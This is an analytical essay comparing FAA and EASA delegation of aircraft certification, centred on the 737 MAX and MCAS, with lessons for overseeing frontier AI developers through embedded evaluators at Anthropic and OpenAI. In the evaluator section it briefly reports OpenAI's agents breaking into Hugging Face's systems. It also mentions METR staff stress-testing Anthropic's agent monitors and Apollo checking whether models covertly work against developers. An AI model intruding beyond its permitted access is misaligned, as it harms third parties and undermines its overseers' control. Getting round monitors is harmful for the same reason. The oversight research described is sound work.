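Protecting people who object will not help if nobody sees anything to object to. Barkett and colleagues apply to AI the sociologist Diane Vaughan's concept of the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation repeatedly breaks one of its own safety norms without harm until its staff regard the practice as normal. Vaughan developed the concept by studying the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 and killed seven astronauts. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights,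 but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. On the night before the last launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that launching was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift, none of which requires anyone to be dishonest. Commercial or political pressure makes safety work seem like an obstacle, and past success gives false reassurance. The division of labour keeps information from the people who need it, a problem Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Over time, regulators become less independent of the companies they oversee.

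Barkett and colleagues see all four in AI. Competition gives developers a reason to hurry, and developers treat a model's release without incident as evidence that their tests were good. Safety researchers have resigned from OpenAI and other companies, complaining that products took priority over safety. Developers also conduct and enforce their own evaluations. Most of the evidence comes from public statements and earlier research, not from observation inside the companies, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove their case. The resignations and the repeated changes to safety policies would also fit organisations that were learning under difficult conditions. They concede that AI developers are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was, but doubt that awareness is enough.

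Barkett and colleagues' choice of cases limits their argument further. *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the MAX all ended badly, so they cannot show how often organisations under similar pressure avoid disaster. The MAX is also a poor example of normalized deviance, their central idea. They write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks, but the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor. The MAX had also been in service for only 17 months when the first one crashed, so years of near misses could not have made its failures seem normal. The MAX is better evidence for structural secrecy. Its closest example of normalized deviance may be the unvalidated assumptions about pilots that Boeing carried over from earlier aircraft.

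Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to test their theory. If developers are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about safety, but if they are drifting, the changes should follow competitors' moves and mostly loosen the rules. Anthropic's 2026 revisions are mixed evidence. In February it dropped its pledge to pause, citing competitors' behaviour, as drift predicts. In April it made the rules stricter by letting its trustees request outside reviews. Because Anthropic announced the February change and argued for it publicly, that change looks more like a deliberate choice than the unnoticed drift Vaughan described.

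Barkett and colleagues recommend giving safety teams the authority to delay or halt a release, which managers under pressure to ship could not overrule. Companies would also have to answer safety objections in writing. These rules would give an employee at an AI company something close to a unit member's power to refuse a finding. But if they existed only in company policy, the company could remove them when they became expensive. Boeing, by contrast, needs the FAA's approval for the manual that governs its unit, so it cannot take away a unit member's authority on its own.

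## Whether a regulator can check work it could not do itself

A unit member at Boeing can refuse to make a finding or can take a concern to the FAA, but this achieves little unless someone at the agency has the time and knowledge to act on it. In 2019 that job belonged mainly to the FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 people there and about 1,500 in Boeing's ODA. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers:

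1,500 / 45 ≈ 33 (people in Boeing's ODA for each member of the FAA office)

1,500 / 24 ≈ 63 (people in Boeing's ODA for each engineer in the FAA office)

These ratios exaggerate the imbalance. Unit members also do ordinary work for Boeing, the office could borrow specialists from elsewhere in the FAA, and a supervisor never needs as many people as it supervises. A greater worry is that the office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five programmes (the 737, 747, 767, 777 and 787), and some of them were new engineers with limited experience of airworthiness. The MAX project alone had about 90 certification plans.

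The office's engineers also had two jobs that competed for their time. They had to review Boeing's evidence and make the findings the FAA had kept for itself, and they had to audit Boeing's unit, on site and from their desks. Keeping more of the MAX findings would have left them less time for supervision. Delegating more would have freed some time, but left them with more of Boeing's decisions to supervise and less first-hand knowledge of the aircraft. The panel wanted the office to have enough experienced specialists that it would never delegate a finding just because it had nobody to make it.

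### People, expertise and information

A regulator can be short of people, expertise or information, and hiring more staff solves only part of the problem.

Hiring many engineers at once might at first leave experienced staff with less time for Boeing's designs. Of the office's 24 engineers, 18 were at working level and six were senior. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish how many of the 18 had only recently started, but it warned that training beginners could take up the time of senior engineers and programme managers.

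The FAA also lacked particular kinds of expertise, which more staff from other fields could not have supplied. The safety of MCAS depended on pilots reacting quickly and correctly, a human factors question, and the panel found very few human factors specialists in the agency's whole certification organisation. The panel also suspected that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had been too little involved in the project to have the technical insight needed to assess compliance. Some knowledge of a design comes only from working on it, so a regulator that steps back from a project may find it hard to step in again later.

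In the case of MCAS, the FAA's most obvious shortage was information. The panel wrote that the agency was "not completely unaware" of the software, but that disconnected groups had each received only fragments of information. The engineer who reviewed the safety assessment had an outdated version, while the agency's test pilots knew how the aircraft now behaved. Doubling the FAA's staff might not have fixed this if the additional reviewers had also received the outdated version.

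Checking most designs takes less expertise than producing them. An FAA engineer who could not have designed MCAS could still have asked what it would do if its sensor gave a false reading. But the engineer would have needed to know that MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and enough about flight controls to recognize the danger. Expertise can partly make up for missing information, because an expert is more likely to notice what a document leaves out.

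### Choosing what to examine

The FAA had two technical staff for each aircraft programme, so it could examine only a small part of a design closely. It needed to know something about the whole design to choose that part well. MCAS deserved attention because it used the stabiliser in a new way, relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly, but an engineer would have had to do much of the review to learn all that.

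The Joint Authorities Technical Review found it unclear how items were chosen for the FAA's Boeing office to see. Other authorities use sensible criteria, such as novelty, but the company can influence how they are applied. Boeing's engineers did not think MCAS was novel, and the hazard class they gave it depended on their own assumptions about pilots. If a regulator accepts a company's hazard labels and uses them to decide what to examine, it has in effect delegated that decision too.

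The panel recommended two rules that would make the choice depend less on the company's judgement. Manufacturers would have to flag and properly describe any change in what a system does as early as possible, whatever hazard class they had provisionally given it. The FAA would also be directly involved whenever a manufacturer used a flight control surface in a new way. An engineer can apply the second rule without working out how dangerous the new use is. Either rule would probably have brought MCAS to the FAA's attention.

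The drawback of the first rule is the amount of material it would produce. Boeing's list of 201 differences between the MAX and the previous 737 mentioned MCAS, so a mention alone is not enough. But two engineers who received full descriptions of all 201 would still have to decide which to read first.

The problem may be worse for AI. An aircraft manufacturer can at least list the systems it has changed, but a developer that retrains a model often cannot say which of the model's abilities have changed until someone tests them. Unless a regulator had its own early test results, it would rely mainly on the developer's to learn what to examine.

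### Would FAA involvement have changed MCAS?

The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS "would likely have resulted in design changes that would have improved safety". This is the strongest claim anyone has made for what a better-informed regulator could have achieved, and it depends on several steps. The panel thought fully informed FAA engineers would probably have required an issue paper, and that work on the paper would probably have revealed the danger from the stabiliser. Boeing would then have had to change the design.

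Several likely steps can add up to an uncertain result. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of these three steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

The chance of a design change by this route would then be about even. The overall chance could be higher, because FAA engineers might also have brought about a change by asking about the single sensor or the pilots' reaction times.

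The panel's members were well placed to judge the first two steps, because they came from authorities that certify aircraft and those from the FAA had not worked on the MAX. Later events also give their judgment some support. FAA engineers found fault with Boeing's safety assessment once they had a full account of MCAS in January 2019, but by then one aircraft had crashed and the engineers knew where to look.

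The last step, from an engineer's objection to a change in MCAS, is the weakest. FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, so an objection might not have changed MCAS. Even after the first crash, the agency was slow. Its managers had not finished reviewing the draft report on MCAS when the second aircraft crashed more than four months later. The panel's belief is therefore good evidence that informed engineers would have raised the problem, but weaker evidence that Boeing would have had to fix it. It does not support the idea that a larger staff would have helped if Boeing had sent the FAA the same documents.

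### What public AI institutes can demand

Three public bodies come closest to doing for AI what the FAA's Boeing office does for aircraft: the UK AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, and the European Commission's AI Office. The British and American bodies test models by agreement with the developers and cannot legally compel access.

The AI Office does have such a power. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, which would help if its own staff lacked the skills.

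The power to demand information is most useful to officials who know what to ask for. The FAA was entitled to ask Boeing anything about MCAS, but its engineers did not ask the right questions until after the Lion Air crash.

AI regulators also face a shortage of expertise that better salaries cannot fix. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both AI companies and outside evaluators acknowledge that the science of evaluation is far from good enough to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said that results become less reliable when evaluators test several models working together instead of a single model. The FAA could in principle have hired a human factors specialist who knew how to test Boeing's assumptions about pilots, but for some questions about AI, no such specialist exists yet at either the regulator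 or the developer.

### The pledge to embed evaluators

In the United States, the leading developers have offered to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but for another organisation. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal in full.

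The idea built on shorter visits. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent mid-February to mid-March 2026 assessing the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks in the same period trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents.

A visit to OpenAI showed how hard it can be for outsiders to check this work even when a company lets them in. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment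 and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The investigators were short of people and time, so they delegated work to a tool they did not fully trust, much as an understaffed FAA office might delegate to a company. The investigators did disclose this. Future evaluators will probably depend on AI agents even more as the volume of records grows, and they will need a way to check the agents too.

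### What Anthropic allows

Anthropic was the first to put the pledge into practice. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

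Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, and METR can object publicly to a cut without revealing what it contained. These terms seem to be the result of hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

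Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said that after the review it may give SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

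Confidentiality also limits the evaluators' expertise. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors, and that even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work. This caution is understandable because METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models. But supervisors learn a lot by comparing companies. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noticed several of the oddities in Boeing's arrangements because its members knew how other manufacturers did things.

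### What OpenAI allows

OpenAI's programme started later and is more restrictive. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which sounds closer to consulting than auditing.

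Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and many records of earlier runs. They may request more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to employee-level access.

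| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, with some categories of information excluded | No veto on findings about risk, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models, tests and records | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish no results on internal-only models |

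The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these limits, because the public has no other way to learn about those models. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them. It can also say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will list the requests that OpenAI turned down.

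NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems right on the published terms, though a fuller assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027 could bring the programme closer to the pledge.

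The rules on conversations with staff resemble Boeing's limits on contact between its unit members and FAA engineers. If an OpenAI employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, but an employee with a sensitive concern may not want the company to know about the conversation.

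In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

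### Money and authority

The evaluators have avoided some conflicts of interest by not taking payment from the companies they review. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce is also not taking payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace.

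Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, and Accenture appears to fail that test. Accenture can offer far more staff than a small non-profit, so a developer that wants a large team quickly may have to accept a less independent one.

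Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent, because the company still controls access. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The terms Anthropic published a month later answer part of his criticism, because they let METR publish without a veto. Six people is also three times the technical staff the FAA's Boeing office had for each aircraft programme, although nobody knows how many are needed to check a frontier AI developer.

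His point about authority still holds. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank that dislikes their conclusions cannot ask them to leave. METR can tell the public that Anthropic has underestimated a risk, which could embarrass the company or prompt a legislature to act, but Anthropic would decide whether to release the model. The FAA's two technical staff on the 737 knew too little about MCAS, but they worked for an agency that could have refused to certify the aircraft.

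## Whether the European system of approved design organisations does better

No aviation authority has enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so they all rely on manufacturers to do some of it. The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees act on its behalf. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves the company itself as a competent designer, through a Design Organisation Approval (DOA). The company then declares in its own name that its design complies with the rules, and EASA decides how much of the evidence to examine.

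*Analysis of the Organization Designation Authorization in Aircraft Certification* (Winkeler, Andrade and Oliveira, 2022) argues that the FAA should learn from the European system, mainly because it separates the company's role from the regulator's more clearly. The paper concedes that nobody has established what part the American system played in the MAX accidents. It does not compare the safety records of aircraft certified under the two systems, so its case for Europe rests on how the European rules are supposed to work.

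### One design change under both systems

Suppose a manufacturer adds software that raises an airliner's spoilers, which are panels on the wings, to reduce the strain on the wings in turbulence. An engineer at the company analyses what would happen if the spoilers rose at the wrong moment, and concludes that the pilots could cope. Up to this point, the American and European systems are the same.

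In the United States, an FAA engineer decides whether the analysis shows compliance for items the FAA has retained, and a member of the company's unit decides for items the FAA has delegated. Some items need no verification, according to Winkeler and colleagues. The company signs a statement that the design complies, and the FAA amends the type certificate.

In Europe, a compliance verification engineer checks and signs the analysis. The engineer works for the company and acts only on its behalf, but must not have created the data. The company's airworthiness office confirms that the documents are complete, and EASA also examines the analysis if it has decided to. The head of the design organisation then signs a declaration of compliance, and EASA approves the change.

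If the analysis was wrong, the mistaken finding in the United States was legally the FAA's, even if a company employee made it. In Europe, the company did both the analysis and its verification. Winkeler and colleagues, drawing on a 2022 report by the US Government Accountability Office, suggest that the American arrangement could weaken a company's sense of accountability. That is plausible, but an American manufacturer also remains legally responsible for its own statement of compliance.

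| Step | United States (ODA) | Europe (DOA) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the change | A company engineer | A company engineer |
| Verifying the analysis | FAA staff or a unit member, for items that need it | A company verification engineer, for every compliance document |
| Whom the verifier acts for | The FAA | The company |
| Declaring compliance | The company | The head of the company's design organisation |
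| Making the finding | The FAA, or a unit member on its behalf | The company determines compliance and EASA checks what it chooses |
| Approving the change | The FAA | EASA, or the company itself for minor changes and some repetitive major ones |
| Scope of the company's own audits | The unit's work for the FAA | The whole certification process |
| Answering for an error | The company for its design and statement, the FAA for the finding | The company for its design, verification and declaration, EASA for its approval |

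The European system is closer to literal self-certification than the American one, because no one inside the company acts for the regulator. Anyone who objects to Boeing's unit because its members work for Boeing should object at least as strongly to European verification engineers.

### What EASA approves

EASA's rules for design organisation approvals, which open with *21.A.231 Scope*, say a company must have a design management system headed by one accountable manager. Part of the system covers safety management, such as finding hazards and encouraging staff to report them. The rest is design assurance, which controls the design work and checks that the results comply.

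An EASA team audits the company before EASA grants the approval. Under EASA's *21.B.430 Initial certification procedure*, the team should consider whether the company has enough qualified staff for the work it wants to do, and look at its management, facilities and main processes. The approval has no expiry date, but EASA can investigate the company and revoke the approval.

Compliance verification engineers sign every document a company uses to show compliance, including test plans. The company normally nominates one engineer for each subject. They may work alongside the people preparing the data, which helps them understand it but may also make them less willing to challenge it.

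A separate monitoring function checks whether the company is following the rules and whether its system is good enough. The United Kingdom kept its own version of these rules after leaving the European Union. Under its Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *AMC1 21.A.239(e) Design management system*, monitoring staff should have access to every part of the design organisation. An existing quality department may do the monitoring. The monitors are independent of the people whose work they check, but they still work for the company.

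In return for all this, the company receives what the rules call privileges. It can classify changes as minor or major, and approve the minor ones without EASA. It can also approve certain major changes if three conditions hold:

- The design and its installation are basically the same as in a project that EASA has already approved for that company.
- The certification process repeats an earlier one.
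- In the latest comparable project, EASA rated the company's performance as medium or high and thought an unnoticed failure to comply was unlikely.

A company could use this privilege to fit familiar equipment to another aircraft, but a new flight control function would not qualify.

The privileges weaken the legal contrast with delegation. When a company approves a minor change, it makes a decision that would otherwise be the regulator's, much as a unit member does. EASA's guidance describes a company's airworthiness office as granting certain approvals "on behalf of EASA".

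### How EASA chooses what to examine

EASA calls the depth of its own checking its level of involvement. The company divides its certification programme into groups of related tests and analyses. It has to propose how closely EASA should check them, and EASA then decides. EASA's *Proposed CM-21.A/21.B-001 Issue 01* traces the requirement for a company proposal to an opinion the agency published in 2016.

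EASA decides its level of involvement by considering how likely it is that some part of the design breaks a rule without anyone having noticed, and how much that would matter for safety or the environment. The UK CAA's *21.B.100 Level of involvement* prescribes the same two considerations for British regulators. EASA's *Criteria for the determination of the Agency's level of involvement* names at least four criteria for judging them: novelty, complexity, severity and the performance of the organisation. EASA chose not to add weighting factors for novelty or complexity, to keep the process simple.

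A good record can therefore earn a company less scrutiny. That is sensible for routine work, but it could delay the discovery of a trusted company's first serious mistake. The UK CAA's *Level of involvement (LoI) in projects for minor changes and minor repairs* limits this danger by putting every critical design in the same risk class as a novel or complex one from an inexperienced company, however good the applicant's record is.

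EASA's published criteria are an improvement on the FAA's selection of items, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review found unclear. But EASA still applies them to the company's own description of the design. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS novel, and they assumed that pilots would quickly correct its failures. A European regulator who accepted both views would have had little reason to look closely at MCAS.

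The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own staff rather than delegating them, so a bad initial choice was not its main problem. A rule requiring the regulator to reconsider its involvement when a design changes would have helped most. Europe has such a rule, at least on paper. The company's airworthiness office should tell EASA about any difficulty or event that might call for a different level of involvement.

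EASA could not have applied this version of the rule when it first reviewed the MAX. According to the training firm SASSofia (2020), in June 2019 the European Commission published the regulation that introduced it. EASA (2019) issued its detailed criteria the following month, more than two years after the FAA had certified the aircraft.

### MCAS under European rules

The European ban on verifying one's own work would have made a definite difference to the MAX. The FAA and Boeing's unit told the US inspector general's staff that, in some cases, an engineer had worked on a MAX design and then approved it as a member of the unit. Winkeler and colleagues point out that FAA policy forbade conflicting duties but defined them vaguely, and did not specifically forbid engineers from approving their own work. European rules do forbid it, although the FAA could impose the same ban without adopting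 a new legal form.

European monitoring also covers more than the self-audits by Boeing's unit did. Eight of the unit's eleven self-audits between 2013 and 2019 recorded concerns about undue pressure. But the audits were meant to check the unit's work for the FAA, not whether the engineers who designed MCAS had kept their safety assessment up to date. European monitors could have checked that, if they had picked the right part of a very large project to examine.

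Separate verification might have helped less than one might expect. Boeing did not revise the system safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speed, so a verification engineer would have had no new document to sign. To catch the omission, the engineer would have had to know about the flight tests and ask why the analysis had not changed.

The duty to tell EASA about such events would also have depended on Boeing recognising that this one mattered. A European company could have ignored a general warning like the one an adviser to Boeing's unit gave in an internal email in 2016. The adviser wrote that Boeing was not clear enough when it notified the FAA of late changes, and doubted that the FAA or the unit's own members understood what they were approving once certification flight tests had begun.

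A European verification engineer may also find it harder to refuse. A unit member who rejects a document does so with the FAA's authority, but a verification engineer's refusal is internal to the company. Managers could not properly ignore it, because the company must follow its own EASA-approved procedures, but they could look for another engineer to take over the subject. EASA guidance asks companies to commit to not blaming staff for honest mistakes, which protects people who report problems more than people who block an approval.

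Europe's treatment of pilot training might have helped more with the MAX than its verification engineers. In Europe, a company's declaration of compliance covers both the design and the operational suitability data, which include material for training crews. Winkeler and colleagues explain that EASA requires all of this before it issues the type certificate, whereas the FAA lets a manufacturer meet the operational requirements after certification but before the aircraft enters service. On the MAX, the officials responsible for pilot training did not know what the test pilots knew about MCAS. A single declaration gives a company a reason to make its engineers and training specialists share information, although Boeing could still have left MCAS out of both sets of documents.

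Some of what went wrong came from outdated standards rather than from who verified the analysis. In 2001 a working group recommended changes to the main US rule on the safety of aircraft systems, and the FAA had still not made them when Boeing certified the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this delay let manufacturers rely on "geriatric guidance". A unit member or European verification engineer whose only job is to check a design against the standard cannot make it safer than the standard requires.

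### EASA's approval and later review of the MAX

EASA also approved the MAX in 2017, but it did not apply the European system to Boeing, so its approval does not show that the system would have failed in the same way. Under an agreement between the United States and the European Union that took effect in 2011, each side relies heavily on the other's certification of its own manufacturers' aircraft, and Boeing did not need a DOA. EASA relied partly on findings by the FAA, which had relied partly on findings by Boeing's unit, so both agencies could miss a mistake at Boeing.

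EASA did examine some things itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review records that one of EASA's formal review papers on the MAX recommended making Boeing's analysis of single and multiple failures across the whole aircraft a certification document. The analysis was directly relevant to the danger, but Boeing kept it internal, and EASA approved the aircraft anyway. Boeing also left the safety assessment for the whole aircraft out of its certification plan. Someone told the review panel that the authorities had agreed to this, but the panel found no separate record of the agreement.

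Receiving the failure analysis might not have been enough, because Boeing did not update it after adding MCAS. But an experienced reader might have asked why it left out a false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor. EASA's recommendation is good evidence both that its staff knew what to examine and that a recommendation achieves little if the manufacturer can decline it and still get the approval.

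The FAA, EASA and Canada's regulator had also each reviewed Boeing's development assurance on the MAX, the process that is supposed to catch mistakes in requirements and design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later found many instances in which that process fell short of the industry standard's aims for an integrated design. It described its work as a supplement to the three earlier reviews, with the advantage of knowing about the crashes. This is the most worrying evidence for supporters of the European system, because design organisation approval depends on regulators being able to tell whether a company's process is sound. Three regulators had examined Boeing's process, and MCAS still reached airline service, though a review of one aircraft programme is narrower than the continuing oversight of an approved design organisation.

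After the second crash, EASA stopped relying on the FAA's judgement of the MAX. It suspended flights on March 12, 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then did its own design review, which went beyond MCAS to cover the rest of the flight controls and how crews would handle failures. Its pilots also flew their own test flights. EASA let the aircraft return to service on January 27, 2021, ten weeks after the FAA did.

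The FAA and EASA agreed on most of the changes to the aircraft, but EASA also let crews pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning that might distract them, and it temporarily barred the MAX from some high-precision approaches. Boeing also agreed to work on making the aircraft less dependent on its two angle-of-attack sensors. Patrick Ky, who then led EASA, said the agency would do more of its own checks on safety-critical features in American designs.

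EASA could do all this without changing the legal form of certification in Europe or the United States. It needed the authority to withhold approval, enough specialists, and a reason to doubt what it had been told. It had the authority in 2017, but apparently not enough reason to doubt what it was told.

### Design organisation certificates in the United States

The United States came close to adopting something like the European system before it created the ODA. The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) recommended that the FAA certify design organisations and included a draft law so that the agency and Congress could act quickly.

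Under the draft, the FAA would examine a company's engineering, design, testing, standards and safeguards. It could then issue a certificate allowing the company to certify that its own products complied. The FAA could still investigate each new design as before, or issue a type certificate based on the company's certification. It could also reinspect the company at any time, and violating the terms of the company's certificate would be illegal.

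Congress took up the idea in December 2003, when it passed an act that added these certificates to the list in aviation law (United States Code, *Chapter 447—Safety Regulation*, 2011). But the FAA never made design organisation certificates the basis of its system, and Boeing certified the MAX through an ODA.

The most likely explanation is that the ODA was in place before the FAA could issue design organisation certificates. In 1998, the same year as the National Research Council's report, an FAA advisory committee recommended the programme that became the ODA. The FAA already had the legal power to delegate, so it could create the ODA by regulation, which it did in October 2005. The 2003 act did not allow the FAA to issue design organisation certificates for another seven years. By then Boeing had moved to an ODA, and large manufacturers had little reason to seek a second kind of approval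 for much the same work. Congress also encouraged delegation again in 2012 and 2018. This explanation is inferred from the order of events, and the FAA may have had other reasons.

It is not clear that the certificates would have prevented the MCAS failure. The draft law left it to the FAA to specify the safeguards inside the company, and would have let the agency certify an aircraft on the manufacturer's declaration alone. With the same number of engineers and the same documents from Boeing, the FAA might have known even less about MCAS.

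### Which form AI rules resemble

Current AI laws are closer to the European system, because nobody at an AI developer acts for a regulator. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer assesses its own model and reports the result in its own name, and the AI Office chooses what to investigate. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, much as EASA requires a company to follow its design handbook.

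But these laws omit the checks that keep EASA from relying on a company's word alone. EASA audits a company before accepting its declarations, and has to agree to any change in the terms of its approval. An AI developer can start making declarations without anyone checking that it has enough qualified testers, and in California it can rewrite its own framework. EASA also still decides whether to certify a new aircraft type, while no authority has to approve a new AI model.

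Approving the developer could suit AI in one respect, because a single approval could cover many releases. Developers sometimes release models only weeks apart, too quickly for a long review of each one. A regulator could require developers to have safety test results verified by someone who did not run the test, and to give monitors access to the whole company. It could withdraw approval from a developer that ignored these rules.

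EASA lets a company approve a major change on its own only when the change closely resembles earlier work. A more capable AI model may differ from its predecessor in ways that nobody knows about until they test it, so a regulator that followed EASA's example would have to examine most frontier models itself. It would also need a standard for judging whether a developer's testing is competent, and evaluators have not yet agreed on one.

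## Whether the 2020 reform act repaired delegation

The U.S. Congress's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), which became law that December after the MAX crashes, kept the ODA rather than ending delegation or adopting something like the European system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 116-579* described the purpose of an earlier version of the reform as improving safety by reforming the FAA's certification process. If the act had applied to the MAX, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA much more about MCAS, though it is less certain that anyone at the FAA would have acted on the information.

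The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* still allows the FAA to delegate inspections, tests and the issuing of certificates to qualified private people, and to take the work back at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. Congress did remove some of the pressure to delegate. It struck out the duty to "delegate fully" and, as Elias explains, repealed parts of the 2018 act that had required the FAA to set targets for faster certification, partly by making full use of delegation. But some pressure remains, because the U.S. Code still requires the FAA's central ODA office to lift a limit on a company's powers "immediately" if it reassesses the limit and finds that the company's performance meets its objectives.

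### What Boeing would have had to disclose

The act's disclosure rules would have made the biggest difference to MCAS. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must require a company that holds or wants a type certificate for an airliner to submit certain information, even if the agency has delegated the related findings:

- how any system works and can fail if it acts without a command from the crew and either operates something needed to control the aircraft or changes its flight path or speed
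- the same details for the autopilot and automatic throttle
- any failure that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- any handling quality that would break the rules without software to correct it
- the system safety assessments for these automatic systems, and for anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

MCAS moved the stabiliser without a command from the pilots, so under the 2020 act Boeing would have had to describe it in full. That duty applies whether or not a company considers its system new or dangerous. Boeing could still have presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, as it decided to do in 2013, but it would have had to submit the details. It would also have had to disclose the MCAS failure that it classed as hazardous.

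Companies must also report any change to a design or an analysis that would materially alter what they have already submitted. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speed, it roughly quadrupled how far the software could move the stabiliser in one activation. Boeing believed that its high-speed analysis still covered the software, so it might have argued that the analysis had not materially changed, but it would have been much harder to argue that about the design. The FAA must also check at several set points during a project whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. A check after the 2016 flight tests could have alerted the engineer who had reviewed the outdated safety assessment.

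If the act had been in force in 2016, its most certain effect would have been on the pilots' manual. The FAA must now ensure that an airliner's manuals describe every system that acts on the controls by itself, and tell the crew what to do if it fails. The FAA official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual that year could not lawfully have done so. Pilots would have known that MCAS existed, and so would the FAA board that decided how much training they needed.

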